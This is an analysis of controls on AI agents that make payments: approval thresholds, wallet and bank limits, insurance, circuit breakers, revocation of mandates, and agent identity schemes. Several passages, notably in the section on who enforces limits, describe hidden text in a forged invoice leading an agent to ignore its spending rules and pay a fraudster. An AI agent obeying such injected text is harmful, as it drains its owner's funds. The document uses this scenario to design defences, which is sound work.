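An approval threshold based on the amount reduces the number of requests, but a fraudster who knows the threshold can charge less than it. If a popular agent asks for approval above £1,000 by default, a forger will ask for £900. Asking when the payee is new or the account details have changed makes more sense. If that happens twice a month, the owner gets 24 requests a year instead of 720, each for a payment with a real reason for doubt.

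The approval request should also come from the bank, using the details in the payment order. An agent that has been deceived about the payee might write "Approve £900 to your packaging supplier?", and the owner would then approve the fraud in good faith. The bank's request could show that the payment is going to a different account from last time.

### Who should enforce the limit

The agent has the most information about a payment's purpose because it receives the invoice and the owner's instructions. In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) proposes giving each agent a machine-readable file of rules that allow an action, deny it or refer it to a person. An invoice agent's file might refer every change of bank details to the owner. These rules are reliable only if the program that applies them is. If the same model reads both the rules and the invoice, text hidden in the invoice could cause it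 to disregard a rule. A separate program that checks the rules and blocks prohibited payments would be much harder to fool.

A wallet or separate account limits the loss to the money inside it. Freshfields describes prepaid wallets that let an agent spend without approval for each payment, and card tokens with spending controls set by the customer. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant International has introduced a business account that agents can use under set permissions. Automatic refills remove the protection, because a £200 wallet that refills ten times a day can lose £2,000 a day.

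The bank can enforce limits across every agent that uses an account, and it knows which payees the customer has paid before, but it usually cannot see the invoice.

| Who enforces the limit | What they or it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The invoice, the order and the owner's instructions | Hidden text may make it ignore the rule |
| The wallet | The amount and the remaining balance | Automatic top-ups remove the ceiling |
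| The bank | The payee, the amount and all payments from the account | It cannot see the purpose or the customer's accounts elsewhere |

The bank or wallet is the better place to enforce fixed limits on amounts and payees, because a deceived agent cannot override them there. The agent is better placed to check an invoice against the owner's order, and a mistake in that check does less harm if the bank will pay only known accounts.

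### Capital and insurance

Limits also determine how much money a firm needs in reserve. Suppose an attack succeeds against 2% of an agent's 100,000 customers. If each of those 2,000 customers has a £1,000 budget and loses all of it, the total loss is £2m. Without a budget, each could lose £36,000, for a total of £72m. Few shoppers keep £36,000 in a current account, so £72m is an upper bound.

Firms can prepare for such a loss with capital or insurance. Capital is the owners' money in the business, which absorbs losses before customers and other creditors lose money. Professional indemnity insurance pays claims from people who lost money because of a firm's mistakes, up to the limit of the policy.

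A UK payment firm that carries out transfers generally needs at least €125,000 of capital to start, and more as it grows. Under one of the permitted methods, it holds 4% of the first €5m of its average monthly payments and a smaller percentage of the rest. This requirement rises with the volume of payments but doesn't account for how easily customers' agents can be fooled. Banks hold far more capital, partly to cover losses from fraud.

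A firm that only initiates payments never holds customers' money, so it needs €50,000 (about £44,000) of capital, however many payments it initiates. It must also have professional indemnity insurance or a similar guarantee to cover what it owes for unauthorised or badly executed payments. The amount of cover required depends on factors such as the firm's record of refund claims and the value of the payments it initiates. If the law treats the £900 payment as authorised and correctly executed, the compulsory cover need not pay for it.

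The UK government asks in its July consultation whether capital rules suit firms that handle stablecoins and other tokenised payments, but its question about agents does not mention capital.

Whether unlicensed agent providers should have to hold capital or insurance depends on who bears the loss. Insurance covers what a firm owes, so requiring it would do little for customers if the provider's terms validly excluded liability. If the law did make providers liable, the requirement would help customers more, because a company with £44,000 could not repay £2m from its own funds.

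Insurance is the cheaper way to back that promise. If the £2m attack had a one in 20 chance of happening each year (again an invented figure), the expected loss would be £100,000 a year, or £1 a customer. The insurer would charge more than that to cover its costs and the uncertainty, but the yearly premium would still be much less than the £2m the provider would otherwise have to set aside. Without budgets, the expected loss could reach £3.6m a year, or £36 a customer, nearly a third of the yearly price of a £10-a-month agent.

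The provider would still need some capital, because policies have an excess and a ceiling. If the insurer treated all 2,000 claims as one event and the policy paid at most £1m for an event, the provider would have to pay the other £1m. A fixed minimum like the €50,000 for initiators would not be enough for a popular agent. A requirement based on the number of customers and their budgets would come closer to the possible loss and give providers a reason to set low budgets by default.

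## Whether circuit breakers can stop many agents at once

A spending limit protects one customer at a time. If hidden text fools 10,000 invoice agents into paying £900 each, every payment can stay within its limit while the total loss reaches £9m. A circuit breaker automatically halts activity that crosses a threshold, so it could stop all 10,000 agents together. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988. A bank usually cannot recall an instant transfer the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade, so a breaker for payment agents would have to act within minutes. It would do the least damage if it stopped only payments to new or changed accounts.

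### How stock markets halt trading

In the US, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The 7% and 13% halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

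Each share has its own breaker, a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5% band, a share averaging $100 cannot trade below $95 or above $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

Since 2018, the EU has also required each firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue where it trades. The firm must also know which algorithm and which client each order came from. This requirement is a better model for payment agents than a market-wide halt, because one company's software can do great damage without moving the whole market.

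Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no such switch in 2012. On 1 August, it began using new software for customers' share orders, but a technician had failed to copy the software to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders without tracking whether it had already filled them. In 45 minutes, Knight made about 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 orders, and it lost more than $460m. Staff did not know the cause and removed the new software from the other seven servers, which spread the fault to them. If the losses built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have saved about $400m. The market-wide breakers did not trip because the index hardly moved that day.

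### Whether halts calm markets or speed up selling

The US market-wide circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, according to a New York Stock Exchange filing in the Federal Register (2021). Every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and price quotes became steadier afterwards. However, the group could not observe how the market would have behaved without the halts, and its members included the exchanges that run the breakers. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey) quotes the MIT finance professor Hui Chen, who saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold and thinks the market would probably have coped without halts.

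The threshold that triggers a trading halt may pull prices towards it, which economists call the magnet effect. An investor who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with the shares, and those sales push the price closer to the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that predicts this behaviour. It also reports that in S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020, price swings and trading activity increased as the market neared a threshold.

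The exchanges' working group found no magnet effect. On 16 March 2020, for example, the index fell 12.18% but did not reach the 13% threshold. Four days of halts are too few to rule out a weaker effect, but Clapham (2018) studied 3,271 short halts on two European venues in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* and found that trading slowed as prices approached the trigger. These results may be compatible with Chen's, since investors have less reason to rush when a halt is brief and affects a single security.

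Thresholds set too low or too high have both caused trouble in stock markets. In October 1997, a 4.54% fall in the Dow Jones index halted US trading for 30 minutes, and further falls then closed the market for the day. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were much too low. Exchanges raised them, and in the "flash crash" of May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without reaching the new 10% trigger. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker with a first threshold of 5%. The breaker tripped on two of its first four days, and China abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

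Chen recommends looking for direct evidence that a market is malfunctioning instead of relying on price alone. For payments, that would mean looking for signs of fraud as well as high volumes. The magnet effect is also less of a concern with fraud than with share trading, because a deceived agent has no reason to rush payments through before a halt. The fraudster might, but fraudsters already move stolen money as fast as they can.

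### Revoking one agent's mandate

A switch for payment agents could work at three levels.

| What stops | Possible trigger | Who could use the switch | Payments already sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The customer's report, or suspected fraud | The customer or the bank | Final, though the receiving firm may freeze the money |
| All agents from one provider or on one model | A jump in payments to new accounts, or similar reports from several banks | The provider, model developer, licensed partner or card network | Final, though an alert may help several receiving firms freeze money |
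| Part or all of a payment system | Abnormal flows across many banks | The system's operator, with the Bank of England | Final, while payments in the queue wait |

The customer can withdraw the agent's permission, and UK payment law lets the bank block a credential if it reasonably suspects fraud or a security problem. But revoking a digitally signed mandate does not change the mandate itself, so its signature still passes the mathematical check. The bank therefore also has to look up whether the mandate is still in force.

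Another solution is to give the agent a credential that expires quickly unless renewed. Suppose the bank does not check for revocation, and a deceived shopping agent is making 30 payments an hour of £200 each. A credential with 24 hours left could let it spend £144,000 after the customer revokes the mandate. With five minutes left, it could make only two or three more payments.

Revocation normally comes too late for an order the bank has already received, but the customer can usually cancel an order for a future date until the end of the previous business day. An invoice agent could therefore schedule each payment for its due date instead of paying at once, which would give the owner days or weeks to discover a fraud. Revoking the agent's permission would then have to cancel its scheduled payments too, or the bank might send them after the owner thought the agent had stopped.

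Exchanges can correct a late halt more easily than banks can. After the breakers tripped in March 2020, exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades that had reached the market's reporting system after the halts began, according to the Federal Register filing. A bank that sends an instant payment a second after a halt has to ask the receiving firm for help recovering the money, and usually gets little of it back.

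### Suspending every copy of an agent

Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same invoice agent, and each makes two genuine payments a month to a new or changed account. That comes to about 1,000 such payments each working day, or 125 an hour. The provider sets a breaker to suspend these payments if they exceed 250 in any hour.

A fraudster then emails a forged invoice to all 10,000 businesses, and their agents start paying at a rate of 1,000 payments a minute. The breaker trips after about 125 fraudulent payments, in less than ten seconds. If the suspension takes a minute to take effect, another 1,000 payments go out, bringing the total loss to about £1m instead of £9m. A minute's delay is realistic if people have to operate the switch. In March 2020, the futures exchange CME halted trading by hand about a minute after each breaker tripped.

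A patient fraudster could stay below the threshold. At 100 fraudulent payments an hour, the attack would reach all 10,000 businesses in 13 working days, probably before most suppliers complained about an unpaid invoice. The provider could lower the threshold, but genuine payments bunch at the end of the month and would set off false alarms. To catch a slow attack, the provider would need other signals, such as failed name checks or many customers suddenly paying the same unfamiliar account.

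No bank could easily run this breaker alone. If the businesses used 20 banks, each bank would see only about six of the first 125 fraudulent payments. The provider is better placed, but suspending the agent would interrupt the provider's own business and make its failure public. A licensed partner could stop forwarding the provider's orders, and a card network could suspend its tokens. If the fault lies in a model that several providers use, the developer could withdraw that version.

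Regulators have only some of the powers they would need to stop many agents at once. The FCA can restrict a licensed payment firm's business, but it cannot use that power on a provider that needs no licence. The UK's critical third parties regime lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability, and regulators then oversee the services they provide. The FCA's chief executive calls this regime "more important than ever" in the speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026). But the regime covers services supplied to financial firms, so it may miss an agent that customers choose for themselves.

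Mills suggests that the authorities develop a joint plan for AI incidents that affect many firms, and test it in exercises. The plan would define roles and include agreed criteria for escalation. It could also specify who may suspend a provider's agents and who may restart them. Without a rule on restarting, a bank might keep an agent blocked for days because nobody had confirmed that the provider had fixed it.

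### Slowing a payment system

Faster Payments already has an automatic cap on how much more each directly settling bank can send than it receives before the next settlement. Each bank backs its cap with cash at the Bank of England. The cap protects the other banks if one fails. It would not stop the invoice fraud, because £9m spread over 20 banks is tiny compared with their normal payments.

Halting the whole system would be a very blunt response to that fraud. Faster Payments carries more than half a million payments an hour on average, so halting it for an hour to stop 10,000 fraudulent payments would delay at least 50 genuine payments for each fraudulent one. The operator could instead delay only payments to new accounts, but even that would make sense only if the fraud involved many providers' agents or if nobody could tell which agents were at fault.

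### How one fault reaches many customers

Agents can also cause widespread trouble without any fraud. An update might make an invoice agent pay bills as soon as they arrive instead of when they are due. Suppose the 10,000 businesses each have 60 unpaid invoices averaging £800. Together, the businesses would normally pay about £24m each working day, but after the update they could pay out £480m in one day. Many of them might then be unable to pay their staff.

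Mills warns that when a widely used model changes, each firm may see only a signal too small to prompt action. The harm may already have spread across the market by the time anyone recognises the pattern.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already installed it needed repairing, often by hand. Withdrawing a faulty update to an AI agent would likewise stop new mistakes without recovering payments already made. A provider can limit the damage by sending each update to 1% of its customers first. In the invoice example, this would reduce the amount paid early from £480m to £4.8m.

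### Agents that move deposits together

Agents could also drain a bank of deposits by following their customers' instructions. If many savers tell their agents to find the best interest rate, the agents may all move money to the same account on the same morning. Mills thinks money could in theory move continuously if enough consumers delegate their finances.

The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how fast deposits can leave even when people make the decisions. Customers withdrew $42bn in one day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. The bank expected another $100bn to leave the next day, but regulators closed it before that could happen. Most of the deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to panic. Savers with fully insured deposits have much less reason to run, but their agents might still move the money for half a percentage point more interest.

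Bank liquidity rules assume much slower withdrawals. The international standard, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. It generally assumes that stable, insured retail deposits fall by 5% in that time, and that many uninsured business deposits fall by 40%. Silicon Valley Bank was not subject to this ratio, but it lost deposits far faster than either rate.

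A bank with £10bn of stable retail deposits has to prepare for 5% of them, or £500m, to leave over 30 days. If agents managed a quarter of the deposits and moved 80% of that money to a rival, £2bn would leave in a morning. The bank might raise its own rate or borrow from the central bank, but it would have very little time. Regulators could assume larger outflows from accounts that agents manage. Raising the assumption for those accounts from 5% to 20% would require the bank to hold another £375m of liquid assets.

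Some evidence on whether AI agents would panic together comes from *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), which simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. Agents that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund was sound. Language models never withdrew from a sound fund, but they made different decisions in intermediate cases, where the best choice depended on what others did. Their decisions became more alike when each model received its own imprecise information about the fund. The researchers say the framework also applies to bank runs.

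These results suggest that agents built on language models do not necessarily copy one another in a panic. But two agents told to find the best savings rate, and given the same table of rates, would probably choose the same account without having to guess what other agents will do.

A circuit breaker would be a poor way to stop many agents from withdrawing savings at once. An agent told to keep its owner's savings accessible might withdraw them at the first sign of a halt, which is the magnet effect again. A halt would also prevent customers from using their own money. Accounts that require 30 days' notice for withdrawals would slow the outflow without surprising anyone, and banks could pay a higher interest rate on them.

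### What central banks have proposed

The Bank of England has raised the idea of kill switches for trading, but not yet for payments. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) suggested that markets might need circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. On payments, she concentrated on consent, disputes, liability and common standards.

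The Bank of England is also using simulated markets to study what makes agents act alike, working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) article *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) expects future flash crashes to come less from coding errors and more from many AI systems reacting to the same information. He wants stress tests to cover how fast AI systems make decisions and how those decisions interact.

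Banks may also use agents to manage their own payments. SUERF's *From prompts to payments*, a brief on research into agents that manage a bank's cash in a payment system, reports that the agents behaved prudently without special training. It also warns that participants could act alike if many of them use similar models.

The most detailed proposal on kill switches for payments comes from another IMF paper, *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026). Davidovic and Tourpe see a strong case for kill switches because final payments are hard to reverse. They doubt that the model used in trading transfers easily, since it relies on regulated firms, central control and clear responsibility, while a payment agent may work across several platforms. They recommend spreading control across the payment chain, with graduated responses and clear authority to act.

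A graduated response for the invoice agent might begin with a call to the owner about every changed account. If reports of fraud continued, the provider could suspend payments to all new or changed accounts, and stop the agent completely only if that failed.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted in June on sound practices for adopting AI. Mills notes that international bodies are not yet trying to set comprehensive standards, so a provider operating in several countries could face different rules on when to suspend its agents.

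### False alarms and deliberate ones

A full suspension could stop a tenant from paying rent, or make a business miss payday if its agent runs the payroll. Standing orders would continue because the bank sends them without the agent. A breaker that stops only payments to new or changed accounts avoids most of this harm. The landlord and existing staff would still be paid, but a new employee's first wage might be late.

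The difference in cost could be large. The 10,000 businesses in the invoice example make about 30,000 payments each working day, so suspending everything for half a day would delay 15,000 payments. Suspending only new and changed accounts would delay about 500. If each delay cost £10 (an invented figure), a false alarm would cost £150,000 with a full suspension and £5,000 with a partial one. Since stopping the real attack saves about £8m, a full suspension would be worthwhile only with up to about 53 false alarms for each real attack, while a partial one would be worthwhile even with 1,000.

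An attacker might also trip the breaker on purpose. In the invoice example, only about 125 extra payments in an hour would do it. Someone could buy 125 subscriptions at £10 each and have the agents send pennies to new accounts, all for little more than £1,250. The attacker might want to blackmail the provider or email its customers a fake link for restarting their agents. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a badly designed switch could allow such denial-of-service attacks and become a single point of failure.

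The provider could make this harder by ignoring tiny payments and giving less weight to new subscribers. It could also wait for fraud reports from two banks, but the £9m attack would be over before the first report arrived. It would probably be better to suspend payments to new accounts immediately and require confirmation before stopping anything else. An attacker who triggered the breaker would then achieve much less.

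### Agents that nobody can suspend

An open-source agent running on its owner's computer has no provider that can switch it off. The owner's bank can block the account, but it cannot stop other copies of the software, which may use accounts at other banks.

The receiving firm can act without knowing who or what sent the money. If hundreds of strangers each pay £900 into a recently opened account within minutes, the firm can hold the money while it investigates. A fraudster could avoid this by spreading the payments over many accounts, but opening or buying those accounts costs money and creates more chances of detection.

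Stablecoin wallets are harder to control. If an agent holds the wallet's key, the owner cannot ask a bank to revoke it and has to move the tokens to another wallet before the agent spends them. Issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens at an address, but a thief may exchange them for another cryptocurrency first. A safer wallet would require a second key, held by the owner, for any payment to a new address.

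## Whether identity checks can reach the person behind an agent

When an agent pays from a bank account or by card, a regulated firm knows whose money it is because it checked the customer's identity before opening the account. If an agent pays from its own stablecoin wallet, there may be no regulated firm that has made this check. Agent identity, a verifiable credential that shows which agent is acting, for whom and who is responsible for it, would help banks tell a customer's agent from an impostor. It would do little about the £900 invoice fraud, because the agent in that case is genuine and the person to identify is behind the receiving account.

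### What a bank must know about its customer

The UK's know-your-customer (KYC) rules come mainly from the Money Laundering Regulations 2017. Before a bank opens an account for the microbusiness, it must verify the business's identity from reliable, independent evidence, identify anyone who owns or controls more than a quarter of it, and understand what the account is for. Afterwards, the bank must check that payments fit what it knows about the customer. Staff who suspect money laundering must report it, and the bank passes well-founded suspicions to the National Crime Agency, generally without telling the customer.

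| Duty | After a verified customer starts using an agent |
|---|---|
| Identify the customer and its owners | Unchanged |
| Understand the purpose of the account | Unchanged, unless the agent starts doing something new, such as trading cryptocurrency |
| Identify anyone acting for the customer | Unclear, because software is not a person |
| Compare payments with expected behaviour | The bank has to learn afresh what is normal |
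| Report suspicions | Unchanged, but the customer may be unable to explain a payment |

A bank must identify anyone acting for a customer and confirm that the customer authorised them, a duty written for people such as bookkeepers. If an AI agent is only a tool, the bank has nobody new to identify. If the agent provider is acting for the customer, the bank would have to identify the provider and confirm its authority, which is close to what supporters of agent identity want. Regulators could probably settle which reading applies by issuing guidance.

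### Learning what is normal again

Unusual speed and location can make an agent's payments look like money laundering as well as fraud. If the owner of a microbusiness used to pay about 15 invoices a week during office hours, and the new agent pays 60 at 3 a.m. on the last day of the month, the account no longer fits its profile, even though nobody has committed a crime.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, lists warning signs in its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026). They include rapid cross-border transfers that don't fit the customer's profile, and large sums from many apparently unconnected senders within a short time. A popular business that sells data to other people's agents could match the second description every day.

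A bank could reduce the false alarms by ignoring unusual timing and speed whenever an agent is paying, but then a money launderer could escape those checks by using an agent. A better solution would be to compare each customer with others who use the same agent. If customers of an invoice agent typically pay two new accounts a month, one who pays 40 stands out, whatever the time of day. The bank can make this comparison only if it knows which agent sent each order, so identifying agents is useful even where no customer has been defrauded.

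The comparison would fail whenever an update changed how every copy of the agent behaved, so providers would need to warn banks about updates that affect the timing or number of payments.

AI agents also make it harder for banks to decide whether to report an odd payment. Bank staff often ask the customer about the payment first, but a customer who never saw it can only consult the agent's log. If someone has manipulated the agent, its explanation is poor evidence.

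### How a "know your agent" check would work

Proposals for identifying agents often go by the name "know your agent". A full check would have five steps:

1. A registrar checks the company that provides the agent and records the agent's public key .
2. A bank that has already verified the customer links the agent's credential to that customer.
3. A mandate signed by the customer states what the agent may do.
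4. The agent signs each request, and whoever receives the request checks the signature.
5. The recipient also checks that nobody has revoked the credential or the mandate.

If a scheme stopped after the first step, a shop would know which company built the agent but not whose money it was spending. The second step connects the agent to a person, but it need not reveal that person's name to the shop. The bank could confirm that it has verified the person's identity and disclose the name only when the law requires it.

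### Visa's protocol and the open standard beneath it

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol covers part of this process for card purchases. A shopping agent buying headphones signs its request to the shop's website. Under the *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the shop uses details from the request to reconstruct the text the agent should have signed, then checks the signature against the agent's public key. The check fails if anyone has altered those details on the way.

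According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the agent indicates whether it is seeking product details or making a purchase, and sends data showing whether the shopper already has an account with the shop. It can also send payment details. The shop, or a company that handles its web traffic, then checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents.

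The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth, an open method that lets automated programs identify themselves to websites. An operator publishes a public key, and its agent signs web requests with the matching secret key. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains why the web infrastructure company, working with Visa and Mastercard, based their schemes on this method. Each signed request expires after a limited time and works only once, so a thief could not resend a copy.

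Web Bot Auth shows only that the holder of a particular key sent the request. A fraudster can publish a key too, so a shop also needs a reason to trust the key's owner, which Visa's registry supplies. The shop may still not know who the shopper is, but it usually does not need to, because the card issuer has verified the cardholder and can trace the payment.

The protocol would be less useful for the invoice agent. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* says the first specifications apply to Visa's own network, so they would not cover the agent's bank transfers.

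### No register and no common scheme

Mills finds that, with no UK register of agent operators, the market is setting its own standards. One group of schemes serves shopping and payments, and another identifies software used within businesses. The two groups do not work together, and not all schemes within a group work with each other.

Revocation works separately on each platform, so a customer who tries to stop an agent by cancelling its card credential may leave it with access to a bank account. Small firms also face proportionately higher costs if they have to support several schemes, and regulators see only what the platforms choose to disclose.

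Mills wants each agent to have its own registered identity, linked to the digital identity of the human behind it, so that an investigator could trace an action back to the person who authorised it. He does not propose a particular digital identity system for the UK, but he points out that such systems are most useful when nearly everyone has a digital ID. In Estonia, 99% of citizens have one, and India has issued its Aadhaar ID to 99.9% of adults.

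A register could list either products or individual copies. If 10,000 businesses use the same invoice agent, the police could use a single entry for the product to find out which company to ask for the logs. Tracing a payment directly to the agent's owner, or revoking one owner's agent without affecting the rest, would require 10,000 separate credentials. The provider or the banks could issue those without putting them all on a central list.

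Industry is working on common standards. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the body behind passkeys, announced one working group on how agents authenticate users and another on payments, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Google and Mastercard contributed their systems for signed mandates, which the FIDO Alliance will review and develop. Visa has said it will work with several standards bodies, and with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase on compatibility with x402. A common format would let a bank read another scheme's credential, but the bank would still have to decide whether to trust the company that issued it.

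### How an agent pays from its own wallet

Agents face fewer identity checks on a blockchain than at a bank. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that agents will therefore probably first deal with one another on a large scale in blockchain-based finance.

The x402 protocol, which Coinbase developed, adds stablecoin payments to ordinary web requests. It takes its name from 402, a long-neglected web status code that means "payment required". Suppose the microbusiness's agent wants to buy a credit report on a new supplier for 10 cents:

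1. The agent asks the seller's website for the report.
2. The website replies with code 402, the price, the stablecoin and blockchain it accepts, and a wallet address.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to pay that amount to that address. The authorisation expires quickly and works only once.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The seller, or a company called a facilitator that works for it, checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain.
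6. The website sends the report.

Nobody has to give a name. The signature proves that the payer controls the wallet but does not identify the payer. A facilitator can check the wallet's address against lists of sanctioned addresses, but a criminal can create a new address in seconds.

### Who has to check the wallet's owner

FATF applies its standards to people and companies, not to software. Under FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026), a virtual asset service provider is a person or company that, as a business, exchanges, transfers or safeguards virtual assets for someone else, or provides financial services connected with their sale. Safeguarding includes holding "instruments enabling control" over the assets, such as a wallet's key. A person or company that actively facilitates one of these services also counts as a provider.

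FATF's standards take effect only through national law, but they suggest who would have to carry out identity checks on an agent's wallet.

| Participant | Regulated service provider under FATF's definition? |
|---|---|
| A company that holds the wallet's key for a customer | Yes |
| A company that supplies wallet software but never controls the key | No, unless it also exchanges or transfers assets for customers |
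| A business owner whose agent spends the owner's own stablecoins | No, because the owner is not providing a service to anyone |
| The AI agent itself | No, though a company that controls it may be |
| An x402 facilitator that submits transfers for sellers | Arguable, because it may be actively facilitating transfers |
| A stablecoin issuer that sells and redeems its tokens | Yes |

An agent provider therefore has to identify its customers if it keeps the key on its own servers. It could probably avoid this duty by moving the key to the customer's own computer and giving up the ability to use it, even though the agent would look the same to the customer.

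FATF asks whether anyone has control or sufficient influence over a service, so a company can't escape FATF's standards by calling its service decentralised. Control or influence may come from profiting from the service or being able to change its settings. By the same reasoning, a provider that could order its agents to move customers' tokens would struggle to claim that it only supplies software.

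### When the payer's details travel with the money

Banks have long had to send details of the payer and the recipient along with a transfer. FATF's Travel Rule extends this duty to virtual assets. If an agent pays a seller from its owner's wallet, and the owner and seller both use regulated providers, the owner's provider must send the seller's provider the required information about both parties. The owner's provider names the owner as the payer, so the rule can reach the person behind the agent without identifying the agent.

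In FATF's latest survey (2026), 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83%) had passed legislation to implement the rule. The share was 73% in 2025, but part of the rise comes from fewer jurisdictions responding, as the number with legislation grew by only six. Enforcement lags well behind legislation, as 55 of the 91 had not yet issued any findings or taken any supervisory action under the rule.

The Travel Rule is also a poor fit for very small payments. FATF lets countries relax the rule for payments below $1,000. Providers must still collect names and wallet addresses, but they have to verify them only if they suspect a crime. An agent could make 9,000 payments of 10 cents and the total would still be below $1,000. Sending personal details with each payment might cost more than the payment is worth, and it would reveal the customer's purchases to the providers used by thousands of sellers.

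### When nobody hosts the wallet

Only the user of an unhosted wallet controls its key. If an agent pays from one unhosted wallet to another, no regulated firm takes part, so nobody has to identify the payer, pass on details or report a suspicion. FATF calls the missing duty to report a "structural gap". Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of these payments, 58 considered it high, but only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collected data on how common such payments are.

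The payments remain visible on the blockchain, so an investigator can follow tokens from address to address, but may still need a regulated firm to supply a name. Heath Tarbert, a former US financial regulator, is president of Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC. In his written testimony to Congress, *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System*, Tarbert (2026) accepts that tracing payments does not replace identifying customers.

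FATF describes a Singapore case in which a licensed payment firm found that two of its customers' wallets had received $6.15m from an outside wallet. That wallet had earlier received $200,000 from one linked to terrorist financing. The firm could connect the money to its own customers because it had identified them, but it had no identity information about the outside wallet's owner.

Regulated firms can therefore do most of the identity checks when money enters or leaves the unhosted wallet. Singapore expects them to verify that a customer owns the wallet receiving the payment. Germany licensed one issuer on the condition that it check a wallet owner's identity before redeeming tokens. If the microbusiness owner bought stablecoins from a firm subject to such a rule and moved them to the agent's wallet, an investigator could trace the agent's first payment to the owner in one step.

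Identity checks at exchanges work less well if the agent earns its own money. An agent that sells translations for stablecoins and spends them on computing power may never need an exchange. FATF is watching for this kind of closed circulation, in which people buy goods and services without converting to ordinary currency, but says data on it are limited. Somebody presumably set up the agent and can profit from it, but the blockchain does not record who.

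Because issuers can freeze stablecoins, criminals have looked for tokens that cannot be frozen. After one issuer froze more than $29m held by a Cambodian financial group, the group launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as immune to freezing.

### Registering the agent or identifying the human

US Representative Bill Foster wants a legally traceable person behind every AI agent that operates in finance, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money*. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September 2026, he said that one agent's first question to another would be "Who the heck are you?" The article says such a requirement could favour banks and card networks, which already hold verified identities.

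Tarbert, who also testified, was more concerned with the money the agents use. Without US rules for stablecoins, he said, agents might turn to offshore dollar tokens with weaker backing, or another currency might become more common in machine payments. Representative Bryan Steil asked whether the automated programs that settle payments between agents needed more work, and Tarbert agreed. His preference for regulated dollar stablecoins is unsurprising, since Circle would gain if agents used them, but that does not reduce the risk from offshore tokens.

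In June, Rep. Bill Foster had raised a related problem in *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). He imagines agents that settle identity and authorisation between themselves, and doubts that the law is ready for a payment that goes wrong. If the people on both sides were identified, a court would know whom to summon but would still have to decide who should pay. Lawmakers asked about this liability at another hearing on 2 December, where the payments technology company FIS told them to look to existing payment rules, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026).

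The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in September, focuses on the software. It would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to set standards for tracking what agents access, what they do and who built them, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Pushes AI Agents Into the Audit Trail* (2026). Knowing who built the invoice agent would help the owner find the provider's logs, but a bank still would not know from this which customer the agent was working for.

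Identifying only the human is simpler than identifying each agent. A person might run 50 agents and replace them every week, so a register of individual agents would always be out of date. But a bank that knows only who owns the account can't tell whether the program using it is the owner's agent or a thief's, so it also needs a credential for the agent. A public register of providers, combined with private credentials that banks link to verified customers, would meet most of the needs on both sides.

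Identifying agents could also make surveillance easier. If an agent presented the same identifier to a pharmacy, a debt adviser and a political bookshop, those businesses could combine their records of one customer. At the September hearing, Tarbert and the economist Alex Pollock raised a similar concern that a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve could show the government more of what people do with their money. A credential could reduce the risk by giving each business a different identifier, which only the customer's bank could link to the others. This would not protect the customer from the bank, or from a government that could demand the bank's records.

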